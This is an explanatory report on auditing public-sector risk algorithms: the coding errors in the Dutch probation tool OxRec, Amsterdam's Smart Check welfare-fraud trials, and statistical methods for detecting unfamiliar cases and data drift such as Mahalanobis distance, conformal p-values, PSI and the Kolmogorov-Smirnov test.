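Dutch probation workers also use three North American scoring forms for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The probation service never commissioned a local test of any of them. Static-99R scores ten facts that treatment can't change, such as age and earlier convictions. Stable-2007 covers thirteen things that can change slowly, such as loneliness and impulsive behaviour, and Acute-2007 covers seven that can change within days, such as access to possible victims.

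Other researchers had tested Static-99R on Dutch prisoners and patients, using data from 1995 to 2002. Its AUC was 0.74, better than OxRec's, but nobody examined its calibration, so it is unclear whether a Dutch man with six points belongs in the "high" category or the one below. The Inspectorate found no Dutch tests of Stable-2007 or Acute-2007.

The categories are also easy to misread. According to its developers, "high" on Static-99R starts at a 19.6 percent chance of reoffending, while "high" on OxRec starts at 50 percent for any offence and 30 percent for a violent one. Probation workers see OxRec's percentages, but for the sexual-offence forms they see only points and a category. The manuals require a combined score when someone uses more than one form, but the software does not calculate it.

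The three forms may still predict well. The Inspectorate found no mistakes in their code, and the probation service kept using them when it suspended OxRec. But their users cannot show that the forms predict well, and a Canadian court found that a prison service had broken the law because it could not show this about the tools it used.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged five psychological and risk-assessment tools, including Static-99, the predecessor of Static-99R, because nobody had established that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had known about this concern for years and had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The court did not find that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners.

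### Checking the installed code

A local test of the formula will not reveal any mistakes programmers make when they later copy it into the organisation's own software. The Inspectorate compared the probation service's code with the published version of OxRec and found three such mistakes, all present since the launch in 2018.

In the largest error, the programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and everyone else. The Dutch version has separate formulas because people outside prison reoffend less, so the swap made the predicted risks too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.

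The software also treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. By luck, this cancelled the swap for them, because the formula the software used for people outside prison was really the formula for prisoners.

The third mistake was in the formula for any reoffending, where someone had entered the weight for drug misuse as 0.512 instead of 0.571. This lowers the calculated rate of reoffending by roughly 6 percent. A drug user whose risk should be 51 percent comes out at about 49 percent and moves from "high" to "medium".

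Someone other than the software's author can catch such mistakes by programming the published formula separately, perhaps in a spreadsheet, and running the same invented people through both versions. The results should agree apart from rounding. Together, the invented people must use every answer option and every formula. A tester who tried only a prisoner with a short sentence and no drug problem would have missed the swap, because the two versions would have matched. Trying a prisoner on a two-year sentence would have revealed it immediately, years before anyone could have noticed it from reoffending figures.

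The tester should repeat the comparison after every repair. The justice ministry told parliament in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that the probation service had corrected the swap in autumn 2025, but did not mention whether the service had also corrected the six-month rule. If the service corrected only the swap, the repair would have given prisoners with short sentences the wrong formula for the first time.

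### What the 21 percent means

The Inspectorate estimated the effect of the faults by simulation. It generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice. One calculation used the intended formula, and the other reproduced the probation service's software, with its three coding mistakes and two missing inputs.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
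|---|---|---|
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The two kinds of error add up to the widely reported figure of 21 percent for any reoffending. The Inspectorate's own press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), reported this as a wrong assessment of risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". That is too high, and it treats a share of answer combinations as a share of people.

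Appendix B of the Inspectorate's report describes the simulation but doesn't mention weighting combinations by how common they are. A rare combination, such as a married woman with a high income, a long sentence and a psychotic illness, seems to have counted as much as a common one. Severe mental illness is a yes-or-no input, so about half the combinations would include it, but Fazel told NL Times that no more than 3 percent of people in comparable samples have such an illness. The simulation therefore probably gave too much weight to people whose risk OxRec underestimates because of severe mental illness. The share of real people in the wrong category could be well below 21 percent, or above it if the swapped formulas did most harm to common combinations, so multiplying 21 percent by 43,500 assessments a year does not give the number of people affected.

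Fazel thought the Inspectorate's account was overstated. The developers found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent in simulated data for 100,000 people. Fazel did not specify which kind of reoffending this covered or whether overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. If it was violent reoffending, the two sides hardly disagree, because the Inspectorate's figures give an average error of about 0.9 points for that kind. For any reoffending, the Inspectorate's figures give an average error of 5.2 points.

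DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but the simulation measured only how often the system's categories differed from those of the intended formula. With an AUC of 0.68, that formula is itself often wrong about who will reoffend. The ministry attributed the 21 percent to coding mistakes alone, but the calculation also included the missing inputs, so correcting the code would leave some of those categories wrong.

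The probation service could get a better estimate by running the stored answers from real assessments through the corrected code and counting how many categories change. This would show the effect of the three coding mistakes, though severe mental illness would still be missing.

The effect of the wrong scores on people is harder to determine. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the government told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether probation workers would have given different advice, because their judgement can't be reconstructed. But OxRec was hard to ignore. Its result appeared on the screen just before workers had to enter their own conclusion, and the two agreed in 78 percent of cases. An internal training podcast told staff that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, and suggested that they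 might revise it if OxRec's percentage was only one or two points from the next category. In the simulation, the software's average error for any reoffending was more than twice that margin.

### Warnings and suspension

The first public warning, in 2020, concerned discrimination. Gijs van Dijck, a professor of law, examined the research behind OxRec, and Maastricht University announced the results in *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*. He was concerned about the neighbourhood score. Some Dutch neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so the score can bring back the information the probation service had removed.

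A member of parliament asked whether anyone would test OxRec for discrimination (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The minister replied that the neighbourhood score selected people by socioeconomic status, not ethnicity. The probation service answered that its questionnaire did not ask about ethnicity and that the score changed a prediction by only 0 to 2 percent on average. The Inspectorate counted this small effect against the score, because the Dutch human rights institute's rules allow a probable proxy for ethnicity only if, among other conditions, it makes predictions substantially better, which an input with almost no effect can hardly do. In the five years after the warning, the probation service took no steps to measure or reduce discrimination.

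The coding mistakes had nothing to do with ethnicity, and van Dijck had not claimed to find any. But a serious response in 2020 would have required recalculating scores with and without the neighbourhood input, and anyone who did this from the published formula would have got results that did not match the software's.

The Inspectorate told the probation service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, and its entry in the Algorithm Register still listed OxRec as "in use" in mid-December. The service suspended the tool on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The government told the Tweede Kamer that suspending it earlier would not have been responsible, because the change affected the daily work of many probation workers and preparing new working arrangements took time. Probation workers now make a structured judgement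 without OxRec, and a colleague may review the result. The service wants to bring the tool back once it has made all the improvements.

OxRec stayed in use for seven months despite its known faults because nobody had planned how to work without it. A probation service that introduces a compulsory tool could write and rehearse a fallback procedure before launch, while staff still know how to do the job without the tool.

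European law may eventually require more of these tests. The Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act, which would mean it has to meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030. The probation service disagrees, on the grounds that OxRec does not keep learning while in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the Inspectorate's reasoning convincing at first sight, since OxRec's weights come from data. They add that people chose the model's structure in advance, as they do in ordinary statistics. In the Inspectorate's view, the three forms for sexual offences fall outside the Act because people devised their scoring rules, so the tools with the least local evidence may face the fewest requirements.

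### Base rates and Amsterdam's Smart Check

OxRec went into use without a trial that could have exposed its faults. Amsterdam did run trials of Smart Check, a model meant to find welfare applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs what happened from the city's code and documents, and from analyses the city ran for the journalists.

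Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, none of which stated gender or ethnic background. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Under the city's old process, staff picked out suspicious applications themselves. The city hoped that Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations and that a higher share of them would find something wrong.

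Comparing the people in the training data with those the model would screen should already have raised doubts. The developers had trained the model on past investigations, more than 50 percent of which were labeled "investigation worthy". In the old process, staff had flagged only about 7 percent of people. The training data consisted largely of cases someone had already found suspicious, but the model would have to screen everyone.

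This matters because the share of flags that are correct, called precision, depends on the base rate. Suppose a model detects 60 percent of the applications that deserve an investigation and wrongly flags 35 percent of the others. These are round numbers for illustration, but they are not far from Smart Check's. Its first version wrongly flagged 26 percent of Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 44 percent of non-Dutch ones. If b is the base rate, then

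precision = 0.60 × b / [0.60 × b + 0.35 × (1 − b)]

For 1,000 applications, this gives:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 175 | 63% |
| 20% | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| 7% | 42 | 326 | 11% |

Nearly two in three investigations are justified when the base rate of incorrect applications is 50 percent, but only about one in nine when it is 7 percent. The model is equally good at telling correct applications from incorrect ones in both cases. At the lower rate, it still flags 368 of the 1,000 applications because there are many more correct ones to flag by mistake.

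The 7 percent is the rate at which staff flagged people. The true base rate could be higher or lower, because staff presumably missed some applications with mistakes and flagged others without any. The row for 20 percent shows that most flags would be wrong even at a much higher rate.

The threshold of 0.56 has the same problem. Suppose half the training cases were worth investigating and the scores were well calibrated for them. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If the true base rate is 7 percent and nothing else differs, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 7/93, which gives a probability of about 9 percent. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 for a real probability of 56 percent.

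### Amsterdam's two trials

In the first trial, the city ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Smart Check showed a clear bias. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

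The city tried to remove this bias by reweighting the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and mistakes in the data used to retrain the model. When the city tested the retrained model, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags.

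Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged wrongly, and the correction widened that gap. The city had chosen to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model flags by mistake. Lighthouse Reports notes that when groups differ in how often an investigation is justified, reducing the gap on one measure increases it on another. Here, the groups came to differ more in the share of flags that turned out to be wrong.

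From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and this time flagged applicants faced real investigations. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find something was almost the same as under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would not continue with the model.

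Lighthouse Reports blames the excess flags on a threshold set too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city had tuned its correction to one set of past cases, and more than a year passed between the end of the first trial and the start of the second, so the applicants may have changed. Investigators may also have judged applications differently once their decisions had consequences. The published results aren't enough to separate these explanations, partly because the city had completely replaced its old process during the pilot. If it had sent a random fifth of applications through the old process, it could have compared the two processes on the same kind of applicants in the same months.

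Within half a year of starting the pilot, the city found that the model did not work and abandoned it, after several years of development. It could have learned this with less harm to applicants. The city had tested its first model without consequences for anyone, but then reweighted the training data, which produced a different model. It should have tested that model the same way, on new applications, before using it to send investigators to people's homes.

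## Flagging single cases that look unfamiliar

A local test measures how well a model predicts on one collection of past cases. After launch, a few new cases will be unlike anything in that collection. An organisation can look for these out-of-distribution (OOD) cases as they arrive, starting with simple rules for single fields and then adding a score for the whole case.

### Rules for single fields

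At the benefits office, a program could hold back an application if:

- a number lies outside the range in the reference data, such as a household of 40 people
- a menu answer is new, such as a type of employment that the form did not offer before
- a field is empty that applicants almost always fill in
- two answers contradict each other, such as more children than household members.

The rule for empty fields has to run before any other software processes the application. Many programs replace a blank with zero or the average, which then looks like a real answer. OxRec's software scored every client as having no severe mental illness, so a check on the finished inputs would have found nothing missing.

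Simple rules can beat more sophisticated checks. A range rule, for example, would reject a heart rate of 80,000, but a score based on a model's confidence can miss such errors. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested several scores on models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients. It multiplied one input by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a mistake with units might, and used AUC to measure how well each score ranked corrupted records as more unusual than ordinary ones. For a simple neural network on one of the two databases, the AUC of a confidence-based score fell from 0.41 to 0.14 as the factor grew, although larger errors should be easier to detect. An AUC of 0.14 means that if each corrupted record is paired with an ordinary one, the network is more confident about the corrupted record in about 86 of 100 pairs.

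Rules only cover the fields and combinations that somebody thought of, so the ship's cook could still pass.

### Scores for whole cases

Most OOD scores come from research on neural networks that sort images into classes. Such a network turns an image into a list of intermediate numbers, called features. Its last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If f_k is the logit for class k, its probability is

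p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the probabilities the model assigns to its classes. A low value flags the case as unfamiliar. But the score measures how sure the model is of its answer, which is a poor guide to unfamiliarity at the benefits office. The model there has only two classes, "error" and "no error", so the score adds no information to the risk estimate. An application with a 5 percent risk scores 0.95, and one with a 45 percent risk scores 0.55. The score would flag the riskier application, although it may be an ordinary one of an error-prone kind.

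Energy uses the logits before the softmax function removes their overall size:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

Inputs with high energy are treated as unfamiliar, on the theory that familiar inputs produce large logits. Logits of 4 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 10 and 6 (98.2 and 1.8 percent), but the energies are −4.02 and −10.02. However, many risk models have only one logit and treat the other as zero. Energy then equals log(1 − p), where p is the estimated risk, so the applications with the lowest estimated risk are always rated the most unfamiliar.

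The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average, taking into account how the features normally vary together:

D²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. The office can also apply the formula directly to the fields of its form, with a single average for all applications. Suppose income averages 2,000 euros with a standard deviation of 500, rent averages 800 with a standard deviation of 200, and their correlation is 0.8. One applicant earns 2,750 and pays 1,100 in rent. Another earns 1,250 and pays the same rent. All of these figures are 1.5 standard deviations from their averages, so no sensible range rule would flag any of them. But D² is 2.5 for the first applicant and 22.5 for the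 second, because people on low incomes rarely pay high rents.

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new case to the k-th most similar case in the reference data, such as the tenth. It doesn't assume that ordinary cases cluster around an average. If the office's applicants are mostly students in cheap rooms and families in expensive flats, an application halfway between the two groups is close to the average but far from its nearest neighbours, so it gets a high score. However, someone has to decide how to measure similarity, including how large a difference in rent counts as much as the difference between "salaried" and "self-employed".

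Finally, a generative model estimates the likelihood p(x) of each input. A low value means that similar inputs are rare.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | How sure is the model of its top answer? |
| Energy | How large are the model's logits overall? |
| Mahalanobis distance | How far is the case from the average, given how inputs vary together? |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Does the reference data contain similar cases? |
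| Likelihood | How common are inputs like this one? |

### From a score to a threshold

A nearest-neighbour distance of 3.7 means little by itself. To interpret it, the office can set aside some reference cases that it did not use to build the score, calculate the score for each of them, and see how the new case compares. If n is the number of cases it set aside, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of those cases at least as odd as the new one) / (n + 1)

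If 9 of 999 reference cases are at least as odd as the new application, its p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. When the new application comes from the same distribution as the reference cases, it is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand, so at most 1 percent of ordinary applications get a p-value of 0.01 or less. An office that flags every application with a p-value of 0.05 or less can therefore expect to flag no more than about 5 percent of ordinary ones.

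This holds for any score. Random scores would flag 5 percent of ordinary applications and 5 percent of OOD ones. The probability that an application is ordinary depends on how many OOD applications arrive, so the p-value does not measure it.

The 999 cases have to be as different from the data behind the nearest-neighbour score as future applications will be. Suppose the office has several years of applications from the same households. If a household's application from last year is in that data and this year's is among the 999, this year's will look very familiar. First-time applicants will then look unusual by comparison, and the office will flag too many of them.

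Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured this effect on 14 data tables whose rows came from groups such as people, courses or time periods. With 13 of 14 detectors, ordinary rows from new groups looked less familiar than those from known groups. In a table of gesture recordings, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar sources and 0.51 for known gestures from new sources. It was 0.76 for a gesture the model had never seen, so known gestures from new sources looked less familiar than the new gesture. Wu and colleagues address this by holding out whole groups when calculating the reference scores. The benefits office would therefore put all applications from one household either in the data behind the score or in the 999.

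### How many flags are right

Suppose staff at a shelter start to fill in applications for residents. The form has no option for this, so they tick "own household". In one month, 100 of the office's 10,000 applications come from the shelter. A detector catches 60 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

| | Applications | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From the shelter | 100 | 60 |
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 495 |
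| Total | 10,000 | 555 |

Only 60 of the 555 flags, or 11 percent, are right, by the same arithmetic as for Amsterdam's Smart Check. The detector can still be worthwhile, because about one in nine flagged applications is from the shelter, compared with one in a hundred picked at random. If caseworkers spent five minutes on each flagged application, they would need about 46 hours a month, or about 46 minutes for each one from the shelter. That may be acceptable if a wrong payment could make a resident lose their room, but the time would be wasted if the model predicted well for the shelter's residents anyway.

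A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong flags but misses more unfamiliar cases. If the office flagged only applications with p-values of 0.01 or less, it would still flag about 99 ordinary ones. If the detector then caught 30 of the shelter's applications, it would miss the other 70, and 23 percent of its flags would be right.

The 60 percent is an assumption, but it can be compared with results for image detectors at the same false-alarm rate. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors with a strong image classifier, setting each threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary images passed. On 11 older collections of OOD images, the best detector for each collection missed between 1.2 and 48.2 percent of the images.

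They also built a harder collection of 655 images from mistakes in ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One picture labeled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a fish with no class of its own. The best detector missed 65 percent of these images. At the benefits office, that would mean 35 correct flags out of 530. Even these results overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because choosing the best one for each collection requires already knowing which images are unfamiliar.

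### Li and colleagues' objection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that improving these scores will not solve the problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. If it has learned to distinguish cats from dogs by a few features, it can confidently label an airplane a cat because the airplane shares some of them.

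In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues showed pictures of dogs to a small network that distinguishes airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy. Mahalanobis distances calculated from the network's features detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had never required the network to tell the two apart.

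In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on the ImageNet classes and three collections of images from outside those classes. For each pairing of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ordinary and OOD features, which no real detector has. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the hardest collections, so the features seemed to lack some of the necessary information. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can miss OOD cases that sit in a gap surrounded by ordinary ones, and a nearest-neighbour score might find them.

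In other cases the information was present, but irrelevant features obscured it. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ordinary and OOD features. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance using only 32, 64, 128 or 256 of those directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average.

An organisation can't copy this, because choosing the directions required the OOD images. And for one network, the 32 directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. If the benefits office tuned its detector to find applications from the shelter, the detector could likewise become worse at flagging the ship's cook.

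Scores based on confidence have a different weakness. They can flag an ordinary photograph because it contains several objects the model knows. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, each with its own ImageNet class, so the model is rightly unsure which to name. Li and colleagues found that these scores separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUC of only about 0.6.

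Likelihood seems better suited to the task, but it supplies only part of what Bayes' rule requires:

odds that x is OOD = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ordinary)] × [P(OOD) / P(ordinary)]

A generative model of ordinary cases estimates only the denominator in the first bracket. Suppose ordinary cases follow a normal distribution around 0, OOD cases follow one around 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary cases assigns the same low density to −2 and 2, although nearly all cases at −2 are ordinary and most of those at 2 may be OOD. Ranking cases by how unlikely they are under this model gives an AUC of 0.86. Ranking them by their value, with higher values treated as more likely to be OOD, gives 0.92, but this requires knowing that OOD cases tend to have higher values.

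### Attempts to repair the scores

One popular remedy is outlier exposure, which adds OOD examples to the training data and trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on them. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection for most datasets with new classes, but not for handwritten digits. It also reduced classification accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of familiar classes, which the model should still have recognised.

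Another option is to add a class called "other". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but did badly with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, the largest of which was trained on internet-scale image data. On the hardest collection, even its oracle had an error of more than 5 percent, and the best real detector did worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is more positive about large models and calls DINOv2, from the same family, an effective detector. It also reports that simply training such a model further on an organisation's own data made detection worse.

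Improving a model's accuracy can also make it worse at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network and found that OOD detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined. A team that retrains a model therefore needs to test the detector again, even if the new model predicts better.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a detector's success carries over to new kinds of OOD data. They fitted detectors to known OOD images, then tested them on other images from the same collection and on a collection the detectors had never seen. Most of the apparent gain from fitting to known OOD images came from recognising their particular collection. For one detector on ImageNet, the AUC fell from 0.989 on the familiar collection to 0.917 on the new one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, it fell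 from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that used no OOD examples.

Lee and Kang's test would also work for the benefits office. The office could collect applications from the shelter, from another city and from landlords, fit the detector using two of these groups, and test it on the third. In their experiments, choosing a single setting on one designated collection did no measurable harm, so an office with few OOD examples should probably adjust very little.

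In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds to Li and colleagues that some bad results come from a badly built test. One detector had an AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The supposedly OOD class, memos, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUC rose to 0.911.

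Balachandran still found the same kind of gap as Li and colleagues. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to OOD labels separated the groups with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. But the gap was sometimes small. For the memos, plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.985 for the classifier. Li and colleagues are right that the scores measure something other than whether a case comes from a different population, but the two can be closely related. The strength of that relationship depends on the OOD cases, which the developers usually haven't seen.

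The relation can also almost disappear. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on models that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.531. Classifiers with OOD labels did little better, averaging about 0.54, so in most of the 264 tests the models' features contained almost no usable information about whether an input was OOD.

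In 111 of the 264 tests, the model's predictions were no worse for out-of-distribution (OOD) materials than for ordinary ones. In the other tests, the more accuracy the model lost on OOD materials, the better detectors based on distance or density worked.

### When no detector can succeed

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove when a detector can learn to flag OOD cases from ordinary cases alone. Whether it can depends on where ordinary and OOD cases can occur.

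If the same case can come from either the population the developers studied or a different one, no rule can always correctly identify its source. For example, two people may give identical answers on a form although only one of them belongs to the studied population.

Perfect detection can also be impossible when the populations never overlap. A detector learns from a finite number of ordinary cases, with empty space between them. A new case in that space could be OOD or an ordinary one that hadn't turned up yet. More data makes the gaps smaller, but without further assumptions, an OOD population could occupy exactly the gaps that remain. Garov and Chaudhuri show that, in general, no algorithm can overcome this, however much data it collects.

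Detection is possible if every OOD case is more than a known distance τ from every possible ordinary case. The detector can then accept any case within τ of a reference case and flag the rest, which amounts to using the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and τ as the threshold. It will never accept an OOD case, and its false alarms become rarer as reference cases accumulate. If ordinary cases also lie within a region of limited size, the developers can calculate in advance how many reference cases they need. Detection is also possible under certain assumptions about how smoothly cases are spread out.

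We can't determine τ from the reference data, because τ describes cases that aren't in it. The conformal p-value doesn't supply τ either, because it controls how often the office flags ordinary applications but doesn't guarantee how many OOD ones the office catches. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties, such as a gap between in-distribution and OOD cases.

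Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiments show that OOD images are much easier to detect when the names of the OOD objects are known. They used models that compare images with words, and scored each picture by whether it matched the 1,000 ImageNet classes better than a list of other things. Without such a list, the best model missed 71.8 percent of the OOD images. With a list of similar objects from a language model, it missed 51.3 percent. With the correct names of the OOD objects, it missed only 6 percent and could recognise the Denison barb.

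### A form with a dozen coded answers

Many public-sector risk forms contain very little information compared with images. Results on tabular data vary enormously with how different the OOD cases are. The table below gives AUCs from Wu and colleagues and from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, whose results for the two scores here come from one type of network. "Best" is the best of all the detectors they tried.

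| Ordinary cases | OOD cases | Maximum softmax | Nearest neighbour | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tables, known classes | an unknown class | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Intensive-care patients | patients in another database | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Patients first treated in a heart unit | patients first treated elsewhere | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| White patients | patients of other ethnicities | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
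| Patients over 70 | younger patients | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Detectors easily identified patients from another database, perhaps because the two databases record things differently. Their accuracy was close to chance at identifying younger patients, although a model developed for people over 70 may well be wrong about someone aged 30. A rule that checks the patient's age would separate the two age groups perfectly.

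The probation service could in principle flag any combination of OxRec's 13 answers that doesn't occur in the Swedish data, but most of these combinations are missing only because there are so many possible ones. There are more than 2.9 million, and at 43,500 assessments a year it would take over 66 years to see each one even once.

The opposite problem, where a case from outside the intended context looks familiar, is more serious. Thousands of Swedish prisoners could have given the same answers as a 27-year-old Dutch suspect with no job, a drug problem and an earlier conviction for violence, so every score in this section would rate the suspect as familiar. Yet the suspect has not been convicted of the current offence and comes from a country where people reoffend at a different rate.

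Such answers are weak evidence of which country a form comes from. Drug use and earlier violent convictions were only somewhat more common among the Dutch prisoners (30 and 67 percent) than among the Swedish ones (23 and 53 percent). If the two answers are independent, prisoners with both are 1.65 times as common among the Dutch as among the Swedes. Suppose 1 percent of the forms in a pile are Dutch and the rest are Swedish. A form that reports both then has a 1.6 percent chance of being Dutch.

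Even with all these frequencies given exactly, a detector using these two answers would have an AUC of only 0.59. A dozen independent answers with similar differences between the countries would raise it to roughly 0.7. Real detectors would do worse because the frequencies in the new population aren't available to them. Yet the two countries' reoffending rates differed by 15 percentage points.

Coding the answers can also remove the difference before a detector runs. The Dutch software counts full-time parents as employed, so their coded forms are identical to those of Swedish prisoners who had jobs, and no score calculated from the coded answers can distinguish the two groups.

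Adding a field to the form would often help more than a better score. The probation service could record whether someone is a suspect or has a conviction, and which version of the questionnaire they answered. A rule could then send suspects to a probation worker without a risk estimate. The benefits office could ask who filled in the form. If the staff answered truthfully, it would find all 100 of the shelter's applications without 495 false alarms.

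For differences that no field records, the office has to look at many cases together.

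## Testing whether the stream of cases has changed

Once a month, the benefits office can compare its latest 10,000 applications with 10,000 from the reference data. It needs a measure of how much the two samples differ and a threshold above which staff raise an alarm.

### Comparing one input at a time

Banks have done this for decades with the population stability index (PSI). As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a bank may wait a year to learn which borrowers defaulted, so in the meantime it checks whether its customers still resemble those behind the model. An analyst sorts an input into groups and calculates the share of cases in each. If q_j is the share of group j in the reference data and p_j its share among recent cases, then

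PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

A group adds nothing to the population stability index (PSI) if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

The PSI can't detect changes within a group, so the result depends on how the analyst draws the boundaries. The PSI also becomes infinite when a group is empty in one of the samples, for example because the form has a new menu option. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence for inputs with small groups. It compares each sample with the average of the two, so it never divides by zero.

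The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no groups. If F(z) is the share of cases with a value of z or less, the test finds the largest gap between the two samples:

D = max_z |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

With n reference cases and m recent ones, a gap above 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) is significant at the 5 percent level, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large in at most about 5 percent of comparisons.

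The KS test works for age or rent, but not for an input whose values have no natural order, such as whether someone applied online, by phone or at a branch. It is also weak at detecting changes in extreme values. If 1 percent of applicants move from ordinary rents to enormous ones, D rises by at most 0.01, which is too little for the test to detect even with 10,000 applications in each sample. The Anderson-Darling test gives the extremes more weight, but *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation for the DataEval software library, warns that it may also react to noise there that doesn't affect the model.

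### One change, two results

Suppose the office sorts applicants into three age bands, and the population gets older:

| | Under 35 | 35 to 54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference share | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Recent share | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Contribution to PSI | 0.041 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Reference share, cumulative | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Recent share, cumulative | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The PSI is about 0.07, below the usual alarm level of 0.1. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.10, more than five times the KS test's critical value of about 0.019 for 10,000 cases in each sample. An office using the KS test would therefore raise an alarm that an office using the PSI would not.

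The two rules disagree because only the KS threshold depends on sample size. It falls as the samples grow, since chance moves the shares less in a large sample, while the PSI threshold stays at 0.1. Ba gives a rule for the PSI that corrects for this. If nothing has changed, nm/(n + m) × PSI follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. Here that quantity is 5,000 × 0.069, or about 347, which is above the 5 percent critical value of 5.99, so the PSI raises an alarm too. With samples of this size, any PSI above 0.0012 would be significant. With only 120 applications in each sample, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 about one time in twenty.

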